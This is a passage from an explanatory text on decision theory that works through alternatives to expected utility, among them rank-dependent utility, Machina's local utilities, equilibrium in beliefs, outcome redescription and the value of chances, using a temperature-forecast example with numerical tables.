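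Subtracting a multiple of the variance works better, because for small p the variance is also roughly proportional to p. The rule m − 0.05s² respects dominance if all temperatures lie between 10 and 20 °C. With hotter days, it can again violate dominance, even for someone who likes every extra degree. Replacing a certain 10 °C with a 1% chance of 35 °C and otherwise 10 °C raises the average by 0.25 but the penalty by 0.31.

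Carla's formula, −(m − 20)² − variance, also subtracts the variance, but it is an average. The variance equals the average of x² minus m², so the two m² terms in her formula cancel. In m − 0.05s² the m² term remains, so U is not linear in the probabilities.

Allais proposed a rule of this type. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Hagen added to the expected utility a term that depends on the standard deviation and the skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is. On this view, an agent can trade off a gamble's average utility against its riskiness, which is a property of the whole gamble. The simple rule m − s doesn't produce the choices that Allais wanted to defend. It ranks 1A above 1B, by 15 to 13.9, but it also ranks 2A above 2B, by 9.0 to 8.0.

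### Weighting outcomes by their rank

Another approach still multiplies utilities by weights, but lets the weights differ from the probabilities. Early versions transformed each probability separately, and they also violate dominance. Suppose we square each probability and use Ada's straight-line u, which gives 19 °C a utility of 0.94. An even chance of 19 or 20 °C is then worth 0.25 × 0.94 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.485, which is less than the 0.7 for a certain 15 °C.

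In 1982 the economist John Quiggin avoided this by transforming the chance of getting *at least* a given outcome. In his *rank-dependent utility*, the agent starts with the utility of the worst temperature, which is guaranteed, and then adds the gain from each step up, with a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that far:

U = u(10) + r(P₁₅) × (u(15) − u(10)) + r(P₂₀) × (u(20) − u(15)).

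Here P₁₅ is the chance of at least 15 °C, P₂₀ is the chance of 20 °C, and r is a rising function with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the expected utility. For the even chance of 19 or 20 °C, r(p) = p² now gives 0.94 + 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.955. Moving probability to a warmer outcome never lowers the chance of reaching any given temperature, so rank-dependent utility respects dominance.

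Suppose Hugo has the same utilities as Ada, u(10) = 0, u(15) = 0.7 and u(20) = 1, but has r(p) = p². The table gives the value of each of the four forecasts from Allais's problem, calculated both ways.

| Forecast | P₁₅ | P₂₀ | Expected utility | Rank-dependent utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 1B | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.723 | 0.689 |
| 2A | 0.11 | 0 | 0.077 | 0.0085 |
| 2B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.0100 |

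With the squared weights, Hugo prefers 1A and 2B, the pattern that is inconsistent with expected utility. In both problems, changing from A to B gives him a 10% chance of 20 °C, which adds 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 to the forecast's value. It also lowers his chance of at least 15 °C by one percentage point. In the first problem, that chance falls from 100% to 99%, which subtracts 0.7 × (1 − 0.9801), or about 0.014. In the second, it falls from 11% to 10%, which subtracts only about 0.0015.

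The same r can't produce the common ratio effect, because dividing all chances of a warmer day by four divides both values by sixteen and leaves the preference unchanged. Other choices of r can produce the effect.

Rank-dependent utility keeps part of independence. An agent can still ignore a common part of two options, provided that the tickets have the same order from coldest to warmest in all the options involved. The order differs in Allais's problem, because ticket 1 gives a colder day than tickets 12 to 100 in 1B but a warmer one in 2A.

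The agent can no longer judge a branch by itself, so it may not want free information. If Hugo holds 1A and learns that his ticket is 11 or below, he will want to swap 15 °C for the eleven-ticket gamble, because the gamble is worth (10/11)², or about 0.83, and 15 °C is worth 0.7. As in the money pump that starts with 1A, the swap would turn his forecast into 1B, which he likes less, so he would rather choose without knowing.

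Risk aversion also splits into two properties that are equivalent under expected utility. The weaker is preferring the average of any forecast for certain to the forecast itself, and the stronger is disliking every mean-preserving spread. De Giorgi and Mahmoud report that a rank-dependent agent has the stronger property exactly when u is concave and r is convex. If u is smooth and concave, the weaker property only requires that r(p) is never above p.

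For example, an agent might value each degree equally and have r(0.25) = 0.1, r(0.5) = 0.45 and r(0.75) = 0.5. The steady forecast is worth 15 °C to this agent, and the mixed forecast is worth 14.5 °C. But the even mixture of the two, (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), is worth only 13 °C. The agent always prefers a forecast's average for certain to the forecast itself, yet prefers the mixed forecast to the even mixture, which has the same average and is less spread out.

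The economist Menahem Yaari studied the case in which u is a straight line, so each degree matters equally, and r accounts for all of the agent's caution. With r(p) = p², the mixed forecast is worth 10 + 0.25 × 10 = 12.5 °C.

### Whether caution is a third attitude

Rank-dependent utility began as a description of how people choose, and economists often interpret r as the way an agent perceives probabilities. Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* uses the same formula, with the agent's own probabilities, to describe how a rational person may choose. Her agent perceives a 10% chance as a 10% chance, and she interprets r as how much the agent cares about benefits that occur only in the better cases.

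In a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Probability and Philosophy*, Buchak describes the usual view that an agent's probabilities represent beliefs, and for her discussion takes utilities to correspond to desires. Her theory adds a third attitude, represented by r, about how to combine the possible outcomes into one assessment. One way to think about r is to imagine the people one might become after the uncertainty ends, and ask how much weight the luckier ones should get.

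The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between desire and caution with two coffee drinkers. The first loves coffee but can't tolerate more than one cup. The second enjoys each of the first several cups equally, but will give up a guaranteed minimum only for a chance at a very attractive prize. Both prefer one cup for certain to an even chance of none or two. Under expected utility theory, both must therefore have a concave u, although the second drinker would say that two cups are twice as good as one.

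This kind of caution could also explain why Ada requires a 70% chance of 20 °C, although she considers 15 °C halfway between 10 and 20 °C in value. If u(15) is 0.5 and r(p) = p², she should be indifferent when the chance is about 71%.

This explanation would be of little use if we couldn't distinguish a curved u from a curved r. Buchak's representation theorem shows that we can, if the agent's preferences meet her axioms. Those preferences then determine the agent's probabilities and r exactly, and u up to the choice of zero and unit. But we need more than one kind of question to separate u from r. Asked the questions from Ada's original interview, Hugo would be indifferent between 15 °C and an 84% chance of 20 °C, because 0.84² is about 0.7. Anyone who assumed expected utility would record his u(15) as 0.84 instead of 0.7.

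The most direct reply to Buchak is that caution is a kind of desire. Stefánsson and Richard Bradley build on Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which an agent can desire anything that might be true, including facts about chances. Someone may want 20 °C tomorrow and also want a high chance of 20 °C, and a 50% chance need not be worth half as much as the outcome. The agent still maximises an expected value and can prefer 1A and 2B, so the theory needs no third attitude.

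A drawback of this reply is that it allows a rational agent to care what the chance of 20 °C was even when the agent is certain that the day will be 20 °C. Savage's defenders would find this as odd as Hugo's interest in tickets he didn't draw. Buchak can say that caution matters only while several outcomes are possible, since r has no effect when one outcome is certain. Stefánsson and Bradley, however, don't have to explain why agents may combine the same beliefs and desires in different ways. The two theories can recommend the same choices in Allais's problem but explain them differently.

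### Utility functions that hold only for small changes

So far, each alternative to expected utility has had a particular formula. Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, took a more general approach. He was concerned that experiments had cast doubt on a large body of economics that relies on the independence axiom. If U is a smooth function of the probabilities, it is almost linear for small changes in a forecast, just as a smooth curve looks straight from close up. A U that is linear in the probabilities is an average of some u, so near any given forecast the agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser. This u is the agent's *local utility function*, and it can differ from one forecast to another.

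Consider an agent who likes warmth and particularly likes to be nearly sure of avoiding 10 °C:

U = m + 50(P₁₅)².

A small change in P₁₅ changes the second term by about 100P₁₅ times as much. Moving a little probability from 10 to 15 °C is therefore worth 5 + 100P₁₅ per unit of probability, and moving it from 15 to 20 °C is worth 5. If we rescale these steps so that u(10) = 0 and u(20) = 1, we get

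u(15) = (5 + 100P₁₅)/(10 + 100P₁₅).

| Forecast | P₁₅ | U | Local u(15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C for certain | 0 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 2A | 0.11 | 11.155 | 0.76 |
| Mixed forecast | 0.50 | 27.5 | 0.92 |
| 1A | 1 | 65 | 0.95 |

An expected-utility agent chooses 1A and 2A if u(15) is above about 0.91, and 1B and 2B if it is below. This agent's local u(15) is above that value near 1A and below it near 2A, so the local functions predict that it chooses 1A and 2B. The full formula gives the same choices. It values 1B at 64.455, which is 0.545 less than 1A, and 2B at 11.5, which is 0.345 more than 2A. The local approximation gives nearly the same differences, 0.55 and 0.34.

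A single local function can be very inaccurate for larger changes. The local function at the steady forecast gives a drop in U of 50 for a change to the mixed forecast, but the actual drop is 37.5. To get the exact figure, we divide the change into many small steps and use a new local function for each.

Machina (1985) explains in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations* that some familiar results still hold under this method. An agent respects dominance if and only if every local utility function rises with the outcome, and dislikes every mean-preserving spread if and only if every local function is concave. This is because if each small step towards a more spread-out forecast makes the agent worse off, so does the whole change. The Arrow and Pratt measure also carries over, because one agent is more risk averse than another if its local functions are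 more concave everywhere. Expected utility is the special case in which all the local functions are the same.

Machina accepts that completeness, transitivity and smoothness alone predict very little. He therefore adds a condition he calls *Hypothesis II*, which says that if one forecast dominates another, the local utility function at the better forecast is at least as concave at every point. The agent's curves then fan out in the triangle, and the agent is more cautious when its prospects are good. The formula above has this property over our three temperatures, because u(15) rises with P₁₅.

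Hypothesis II implies both Allais's pattern and the common ratio effect. The agent in our example prefers 15 °C for certain to an 80% chance of 20 °C. But if we divide both chances by ten, the agent prefers the 8% chance of 20 °C, which is worth 11.12, to the 10% chance of 15 °C, which is worth 11. The hypothesis also accounts for why the utility curve researchers recover tends to be higher when they use gambles with a larger chance of the better prize.

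The condition makes the theory testable, but it may be too strong because it rules out the reverse of Allais's pattern, which appeared in about a fifth of the designs that Blavatskyy and colleagues surveyed.

### Testing the alternatives

Rank dependence makes a distinctive prediction about forecasts with three outcomes. Suppose a forecast gives a 40% chance of temperature X and a 30% chance each of temperatures Y and Z, where Z is the coldest. With r(p) = p², Y has weight 0.7² − 0.4² = 0.33 if X is warmer than Y, but only 0.3² = 0.09 if X is slightly colder. Z has weight 0.51 either way. So if X drops just below Y, an extra degree at Y should suddenly compensate for a much smaller loss at Z, although the temperatures and probabilities of Y and Z have not changed.

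Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) applied this idea to amounts of money in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*. (Cumulative prospect theory, from 1992, is the version of prospect theory that uses ranks.) They measured how much one prize had to fall to offset an increase in another, and then changed the rank of the third prize. Standard estimates of the weights implied that the offsetting reduction would change a lot, but Bernheim and Sprenger found essentially no change.

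A nearly straight r would explain this result, but other questions in the study showed that people's weights were not close to the probabilities. The participants also did not violate dominance in the way one would expect if they transformed each probability separately. Bernheim and Sprenger suggested that people dislike complexity and so value a gamble less when it has more possible outcomes.

This is strong evidence against rank dependence as a description of how people make such trade-offs. It is weaker evidence about their preferences in general, because a participant who ignored the unchanged prize to simplify the task would also show no effect of rank. It also doesn't bear directly on Buchak's claim that a rational person may weigh outcomes by rank, since she doesn't claim that most people do.

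Larger datasets raise a problem for all three approaches. *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) reports choices between nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles and uses neural networks to fit flexible versions of several theories. Models that transformed probabilities as well as outcomes predicted the choices better than expected utility did. But the most accurate models let the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble in the pair. No function U can do this, because U gives each forecast the same value whatever the alternative is.

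The choices that expected utility fails to describe don't show that any one of these replacements is right, because a theory can fit people's choices among Allais's four forecasts and still predict other choices badly.

### Games without independence

Game theory depends on independence in a less obvious way. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has one, if the players maximise expected utility and can choose at random. In many games, players must choose at random because any predictable player would lose.

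Someone who maximises expected utility and finds two options equally good is also indifferent to tossing a coin between them, so an equilibrium can require a coin toss without making them worse off. This changes if U is not linear. With the rule m − s, with rank-dependent utility where r(p) = p², and with the formula m + 50(P₁₅)², a mixture of two equally good forecasts is never better than either of them and can be worse. Economists call such preferences *quasi-convex*. People with the opposite preferences, called *quasi-concave*, may prefer a mixture to either part.

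Crawford uses a simple game to show what can go wrong. Suppose Iris and Jonas each secretly choose heads or tails. If both choose heads, Jonas pays Iris €2. If both choose tails, he pays her €1. Otherwise he pays nothing. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because Iris wants their choices to match and Jonas wants them to differ. If both maximise expected money, the game has an equilibrium in which each chooses heads with probability 1/3.

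Now suppose Iris uses rank-dependent utility with r(p) = p² and values each euro equally, while Jonas still minimises his expected payment. If he chooses heads with about 41% probability, heads is worth 2 × 0.41² to her and tails is worth 0.59², or about 0.34 in both cases. Tossing a fair coin would give her a 50% chance of winning something and a 21% chance of winning €2, which is worth only 0.5² + 0.21², or about 0.29. So she picks one side instead of tossing the coin. But if Jonas could predict her choice, he would pick the other side, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

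If the two prizes were equal, the game would still have an equilibrium, in which both players choose heads half the time. Neither player could then change Iris's chance of winning by choosing differently, so their preferences about mixtures wouldn't matter. But any difference between the prizes, however small, removes the equilibrium.

Crawford's solution is to require equilibrium only in what the players believe about each other. In an *equilibrium in beliefs*, each player gives a positive probability only to choices that would be best for the other player, given the other's beliefs. Suppose Jonas gives a probability of 1/3 to Iris choosing heads, and she gives a probability of 41% to him choosing heads. Each player's two options are then equally good for that player. Iris can choose one and know which she has chosen, while Jonas remains uncertain.

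Crawford proves that every finite two-player game has an equilibrium in beliefs if each player knows the other's payoffs and preferences and U is continuous for both. If neither player dislikes mixtures, this equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. He thinks equilibrium in beliefs, the weaker requirement, is natural because there is no obvious reason why people should be as uncertain about their own choices as their opponents are.

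Experiments have not shown clearly whether people like or dislike mixtures. In a 1976 study that Crawford describes, Coombs and Huang asked people to rank two gambles and a mixture of them. In 45% of cases, the ranking violated expected utility. Of these violations, 59% favoured mixing and 41% went against it. Three later studies also found violations in both directions, in roughly equal numbers.

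People who maximise expected utility can still dislike mixtures of forecasts. The economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus showed that such people can have quasi-convex preferences between forecasts when, like the road manager, they must act before the uncertainty ends.

An agent can also have reason to prefer a random mixture of two options to either option alone. Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, describe a population whose members can have two offspring for certain or take a risk that gives everyone who takes it either one or five. The population grows fastest in the long run if two thirds take the risk. If each member chose at random in these proportions, they would be acting as if they strictly preferred the mixture to both options, which no von Neumann and Morgenstern utility function allows. Heller and Nehama show that the population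 can also reach the best growth rate without random choice if its members differ in how risk averse they are.

Dekel, Safra and Segal drop the assumption that only the final probabilities matter to players. The conditions for a Nash equilibrium to exist then depend on whether players see themselves as moving before or after their opponents.

Even when an equilibrium exists, its predictions may differ from those under expected utility. Suppose Iris's prize for matching heads rises to €3, and someone other than Jonas pays the extra euro. Under expected utility, the equilibrium chance that Jonas chooses heads falls from 33% to 25%. If Iris has the squared weights, her belief about him falls from 41% to 37%. In both cases, his belief about her stays the same. But if both players strictly prefer mixtures, Crawford finds that raising a prize can move both players' behaviour in directions that expected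 utility rules out.

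## What counts as a single outcome

Every formula so far, whether or not it takes an average, starts from a list of definite outcomes such as 15 °C. But a day at 15 °C can be dry or wet, and Ada may care which. Suppose that a dry 15 °C has a utility of 0.85 for her and a wet one 0.35, while rain makes no difference to her at 10 or 20 °C. If a 15 °C day has a 30% chance of rain, then

u(15) = 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.70,

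which is the number we found from her choices. If the chance of rain is 60%, u(15) falls to 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.55. Her tastes are the same as before, but she now gives up a certain 15 °C for any chance of 20 °C above 55%. If the chance of rain were above 70%, she would prefer the mixed forecast, as Ben does. Someone who knew only the temperatures might conclude that she had become less risk averse.

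### Outcomes that hide a distribution

The outcomes can leave out rain as long as a 15 °C day has the same chance of rain in every forecast. Suppose, though, that a certain 15 °C comes with dry weather, while any forecast that leaves the temperature open comes with rain. In Allais's problem, 1A is then worth 0.85 to Ada and 1B about 0.41 (0.10 + 0.89 × 0.35), while 2A is worth about 0.04 (0.11 × 0.35) and 2B is worth 0.10. She therefore chooses 1A and 2B, as Hugo does, although she maximises expected utility. Her preferences seem to violate independence only because the list of outcomes omits rain.

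Savage discussed this problem in his 1954 book, using the term *small worlds*. A small world includes only some of the details that might matter to a decision, while the grand world includes them all. A consequence in a small world, such as a temperature of 15 °C, is an option with uncertain results in the grand world. People have to use small worlds because nobody can list every detail of tomorrow before deciding what to wear. Savage had no general rule for choosing a small world and considered the choice a matter of judgement.

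In Savage's theory, an option assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, such as hot or cold weather. One of his axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls *State Neutrality*, requires that the ranking of outcomes doesn't depend on the state. If lemonade is better than cocoa on hot days but worse on cold ones, "drinking lemonade" is too vague to be an outcome, and we need "drinking lemonade in hot weather". But Savage also assumes that the agent can rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states. One of these assigns "drinking lemonade in hot weather" to a cold day, which is impossible. The more detail we add to satisfy State Neutrality, the more impossible options the agent has to rank.

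Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids this difficulty because it has no separate category of final outcomes. The agent assigns a value V to *propositions*, which are things that may be true or false, such as "tomorrow will be 15 °C". If a proposition A can be true in several ways A₁, A₂ and so on, no two of which can occur together, then

V(A) = Σ V(Aᵢ) × P(Aᵢ | A),

where P(Aᵢ | A) is the agent's probability for Aᵢ if A is true. Ada's u(15) is an average of this kind over dry and wet days. We can also divide the wet days further. If drizzle at 15 °C is worth 0.45 to her, a downpour is worth 0.15, and two thirds of wet days bring only drizzle, the average for a wet day is still 0.35. We never have to reach a final level of detail, since each value may itself be an average over finer possibilities.

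The probabilities in the formula are conditional on A, so they can also depend on what the agent does. If Ada is choosing between two holiday resorts, she can use the chance of rain at each one. Savage's theory requires states whose probabilities don't depend on the choice, so to apply it we would have to describe her problem differently.

### Whose probabilities

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory the probabilities are given as part of the options, while in Savage's and Jeffrey's theories they are the agent's own degrees of belief. Savage derives these beliefs from preferences. If Ada would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it stays dry, she considers rain more likely. This inference requires the prize to be worth the same to her in either case, so an umbrella would not work.

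Savage's axioms lead to exactly one set of probabilities for each agent. But under Jeffrey's axioms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same preferences can fit two sets of probabilities that differ even on which of two events is more likely. Some philosophers accept this because they doubt that preferences alone should determine what someone believes.

A single choice can involve both kinds of probability. If a forecast gives chances for the temperatures but not for rain, Ada has to rely on her own beliefs about rain. Someone with the same tastes who was sure that every 15 °C day is wet would have a u(15) of 0.35 and would prefer the mixed forecast. So two people who accept the same forecast may choose differently because they disagree about the probability of something it leaves out.

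### Writing the uncertainty into the outcome

We can also include facts about the uncertainty itself in an outcome. Ada may like a 15 °C day less if she spent the night before worrying about the weather. We could then treat "15 °C after a night of not knowing" as an outcome with its own utility.

Defenders of expected utility often use this method on Allais's problem. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that someone who gets the worst result after a 99% chance of something better may feel frustrated, and that this feeling is part of the outcome. Suppose Hugo has Ada's utilities, except that frustration lowers the utility of 10 °C in 1B from 0 to −d. In the second problem a cold day was likely anyway, so we can assume that it causes no frustration there. Hugo still prefers 2B to 2A, but 1B is now worth 0.723 − 0.01d, so he prefers 1A, which is worth 0.7, if d is greater than 2.3.

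That frustration is large, more than twice the difference in utility between 10 and 20 °C. If u(15) were 0.9, d would only have to be greater than 0.1. Frustration on one ticket in a hundred is therefore a plausible explanation only for people who were already close to choosing 1A.

A model of disappointment works better if it allows for degrees. David Bell proposed a theory of this kind in the 1980s, as did Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden. In a simple version, whenever an outcome's utility is lower than the expected utility of the forecast, we subtract the shortfall from the outcome's utility. The table applies this rule to Hugo, again with Ada's utilities.

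| Forecast | Expected utility | Average shortfall | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 |
| 1B | 0.723 | 0.028 | 0.695 |
| 2A | 0.077 | 0.069 | 0.008 |
| 2B | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.010 |

Hugo now chooses 1A and 2B without any extreme feelings. Most of the shortfall in 1B comes from 15 °C, which is slightly disappointing and very likely. If a forecast gives 20 °C with probability p and 10 °C otherwise, the rule values it at p − p(1 − p) = p². Rank-dependent utility with squared weights gives the same value, so we can't tell disappointment from that kind of caution by looking at forecasts with only two temperatures.

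Feelings can't explain every case. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone who faces Allais's problem near the end of life. The draw will happen after their death, and their children will receive the money without learning where it came from. Nobody will feel frustrated, but this person may still want to avoid the risk. We could then include the risk itself in the outcome, as in "£0 after taking an avoidable risk".

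The option that Hugo turned down may matter too. In *regret* theories, an agent feels bad from comparing the result with what another choice would have brought. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2017) extends Jeffrey's theory so that an agent can care about what could have been. A day at 10 °C can then be worse if the other option guaranteed 15 °C, even if the agent feels no regret.

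In Machina's example, a mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin than give the treat directly to either child. She prefers the toss because it is fair. Her preference is harder to dismiss as a mistake than the usual choices in Allais's problem. If the only outcomes are "the daughter gets it" and "the son gets it", the toss is a mixture of the two, and its expected utility can't exceed the higher of their utilities. If we distinguish "the daughter gets it after a fair toss" from "the daughter gets it because her mother chose her", the first can have a higher utility than the second.

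This also explains why the mother needs to toss only once. In Machina's story, the daughter wins, and the son asks for another toss because their mother prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat outright. The mother answers that he has had his chance. With the longer description of the outcomes, giving the daughter the treat after the first toss is already the fair outcome, so a second toss would add nothing.

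### Which differences may count

The same method can rescue expected utility theory from any counterexample. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that we can make any behaviour fit the theory by imagining an agent whose only goal is to behave that way. He replies that many respectable scientific theories can't be tested without additional assumptions. For example, if we assume that players at the world chess championship want to win, we can test whether they choose moves that serve this goal.

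The method also causes a problem for measuring utility. To find the utility of an outcome, we asked Ada to compare it with a gamble between two others. Suppose one of those two is "the daughter gets the treat without any chance process". No gamble can have this as a prize, because the gamble would itself be a chance process. Likewise, a gamble that is settled tomorrow can't lead to "20 °C, known for certain the night before". An agent can hardly have sensible preferences about such gambles, yet the completeness axiom requires the agent to have preferences about them. Jeffrey's theory avoids this problem because it uses statements of the form "A or B" instead of gambles. For example, one of the children could get the treat without a chance process, even if we don't know which one.

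*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) shows how redescribing outcomes can make an axiom trivially true. It uses Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest who takes the middle slice of cake when offered a small, a middle and a large one, but takes the small slice if the large one is missing. This breaks a basic consistency rule that an option chosen from a longer menu should still be chosen from a shorter one that contains it. If we describe the slices as "the largest", "the next to largest" and so on, we can't treat one menu as part of the other, so the guest no longer breaks the rule, but only because the rule no longer constrains the guest's choices.

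John Broome argues in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we should treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. It can be rational to care about fairness, so the mother may distinguish a treat won by a toss from a treat given directly. But a 10 °C day on an odd-numbered ticket and an identical day on an even-numbered one would presumably count as the same outcome, and if someone preferred one to the other, any resulting violations of independence would remain violations.

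Broome's restriction gives the theory some content, but it requires us to decide what it is rational to care about before we can apply the axioms. Hugo disagrees with Savage's defenders about whether it is rational to care about a missed guarantee, and the restriction can't settle who is right.

Baccelli and Mongin think such restrictions fail to address the main defects of redescription. They prefer to develop each proposal with the tools of decision theory and see what it implies. For Allais's problem, they use theories of regret and disappointment and find that the developed theory can either keep the axiom that Allais's choices appear to violate or reproduce those choices, but not both. The disappointment rule in the table, for instance, reproduces the choices, but its values for temperature forecasts violate independence. They conclude that one eventually has to defend either the axioms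 or the preferences that conflict with them.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends redescription in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014). He shows that we can rewrite the values in Buchak's theory as ordinary averages if utility depends on both the outcome and the option that led to it. In the mixed forecast, Hugo's squared weights give 10 °C a weight of 0.75 and 20 °C a weight of 0.25, instead of 0.5 each. Pettigrew's method keeps the probabilities at 0.5 and multiplies the utility of 10 °C by 1.5 and that of 20 °C by 0.5. Both calculations give the mixed forecast a value of 0.25.

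Buchak objected that utilities for outcome-option pairs are almost arbitrary. If 10 °C from the mixed forecast is an outcome that no other option can produce, we can choose its utility freely and adjust the utility of 20 °C to get any value we like for the forecast. Hugo's other choices then give us no information about these utilities. Pettigrew avoids this problem by calculating each pair's utility from the agent's attitude to risk and the utility the same outcome would have if it were certain.

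Buchak also objects that a rational agent should value ends, but these pairs combine ends with means. Pettigrew replies that people can reasonably care how an outcome came about. In an example from Bernard Williams, someone may consider a death worse if they caused it.

However, Pettigrew's utilities for the outcomes depend on where we put zero. We have used a scale on which u(10) = 0 and u(20) = 1, but adding a constant to every utility should make no difference. The table shows how adding one affects the utilities of the two temperatures in the mixed forecast.

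| u(10) and u(20) when certain | 10 °C from the mixed forecast | 20 °C from the mixed forecast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −1 and 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 |

The forecast always falls a quarter of the way from a certain 10 °C to a certain 20 °C, so its ranking doesn't change. But on the last scale, 20 °C from the mixed forecast is worse than 10 °C from the same forecast, so it's hard to read the new utilities as describing what Hugo wants. Buchak also maintains in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that Pettigrew's argument fails and that expected utility theory can't capture the preferences her theory allows.

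### Whether chances have value in themselves

Stefánsson and Bradley propose a more limited form of redescription, in which people may desire chances. They reject *Chance Neutrality*, their name for the principle that once we know whether something happened, it no longer matters how likely it was. *Chance Neutrality and the Swamping Problem for Reliabilism* (2017) gives an intuitive case for this principle. If you find a lottery ticket and know it has won, it seems irrational to wish it had come from a smaller lottery, in which it would have had a better chance.

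*How Valuable are Chances?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2015) gives two examples against the principle. A mountaineer doesn't want to be hurt, but considers a climb worthwhile only if it involves some danger. Bob doesn't want his father's spare watch, but is outraged when his father plans to give it to Bob's sibling without giving Bob a chance at it. He is content once his father agrees to toss a coin, even if he loses. Stefánsson and Bradley reject the explanation that the mountaineer really wants excitement. They argue that the excitement is a by-product, because she would value a simulated climb much less even if it were just as exciting.

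They also prove that Chance Neutrality leads to expected utility, given Jeffrey's theory and a principle about belief from the philosopher David Lewis. The *Principal Principle* requires that someone who knows the chance of an event, and has no better information about it, believes in the event to the same degree. The proof is short. Let M be the proposition that the mixed forecast applies. By Jeffrey's formula,

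V(M) = P(10 | M) × V(10 and M) + P(20 | M) × V(20 and M).

By the Principal Principle, both probabilities are 0.5. By Chance Neutrality, V(10 and M) equals V(10) and V(20 and M) equals V(20), because the 50% chance doesn't matter once we know the temperature. So V(M) is the average of V(10) and V(20).

Anyone who accepts Jeffrey's theory and the Principal Principle, but denies that a forecast must be worth this average, therefore has to reject Chance Neutrality, as Stefánsson and Bradley do. They argue against averaging mainly from Rabin's results about small gambles, but loss aversion could explain why people refuse those gambles even if nobody cared about chances in themselves. The watch example is better evidence, because Bob values a chance of something he doesn't want.

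Their proposal adds only chances to the outcomes, so it is less arbitrary than inventing a new outcome for each counterexample. But it predicts little unless we know how the value of a chance depends on its size. Bradley (2016), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the value of chances*, suggests that chances may have diminishing marginal utility, in which case the first 10% chance of a good would be worth more than the last 10%.

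This could explain why people often prefer known chances to unknown ones, a pattern that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. Suppose one bag holds 50 tickets for 20 °C and 50 for 10 °C. A second bag holds 100 tickets of one kind, and the agent considers both kinds equally likely. If a chance c of 20 °C is worth √c, the first bag is worth about 0.71 and the second is worth 0.5, the average of 0 and 1. But if the agent values a chance c at c², as Hugo's squared weights imply, the first bag is worth only 0.25 and the agent prefers the second. So explaining both Hugo's caution and a dislike of unknown chances would require a more complicated curve.

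### When the uncertainty ends

Ada may care about when she learns tomorrow's temperature as well as what it will be, partly because learning it earlier can help her make decisions. Suppose she faces the mixed forecast and must decide tonight whether to pack a coat. With a coat, a 10 °C day is worth 0.4 and a 20 °C day is worth 0.8. Without one, the same days are worth 0 and 1. If she doesn't know the temperature, she should pack the coat, which gives an expected utility of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for leaving it behind. If she will learn the temperature before packing, she can take the coat only when she needs it, so her expected utility is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. Learning the temperature before she packs raises her expected utility by 0.1, but learning it after she has left home doesn't raise it.

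In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected utility never has a reason to refuse free information of this kind. She can ignore it and do what she would have done anyway, so it can't make her plans worse. It makes them better if some possible message would change her decision.

Ada may also want to know tonight even when she has nothing to pack, because she dislikes waiting. Someone else may enjoy the suspense. The "no fun gambling" condition excludes both attitudes, because the probabilities can be the same whether the uncertainty ends tonight or tomorrow.

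In *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (1978), David Kreps and Evan Porteus let an agent's preferences depend on when uncertainty is resolved. Agents rank *temporal lotteries*, which specify the probabilities of the final outcomes and when each part of the uncertainty is resolved. Preferences between gambles resolved at the same time still satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but an agent may value a gamble resolved tonight differently from the same gamble resolved tomorrow.

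In a simple version, for each thing she may learn tonight, we calculate the expected utility of what will still be uncertain, apply an increasing function φ, and then average the results. By Jensen's inequality, she prefers to know early if φ is convex and to wait if it is concave. If the graph of φ is a straight line, she doesn't care when she finds out. The table uses φ(x) = x² and Ada's original utilities.

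| Forecast | If she learns tonight | If she learns tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Steady forecast | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Mixed forecast | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The mixed forecast is worth the average of 0² and 1², which is 0.5, if Ada learns the temperature tonight, and 0.5², which is 0.25, if she learns it tomorrow. The steady forecast is worth 0.7², which is 0.49, in both cases because there is nothing to learn. Ada therefore prefers the steady forecast if she has to wait until tomorrow, but narrowly prefers the mixed one if she will know tonight. Asked the questions that determine u(15), she would be indifferent at a 70% chance of 20 °C for gambles that end tomorrow and at 49% for gambles that end tonight. Her u(15) depends on when the gambles end, even though they all offer the same two temperatures.

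Packing can produce a similar preference for early information. If the chance of 20 °C is p, packing the coat is worth 0.4 + 0.4p and leaving it is worth p. The value of Ada's better choice is the higher of these two, which is a convex function of p. So if she asks to learn the temperature tonight, we can't tell whether she wants to plan or just wants to know unless we remove every decision the answer could improve.

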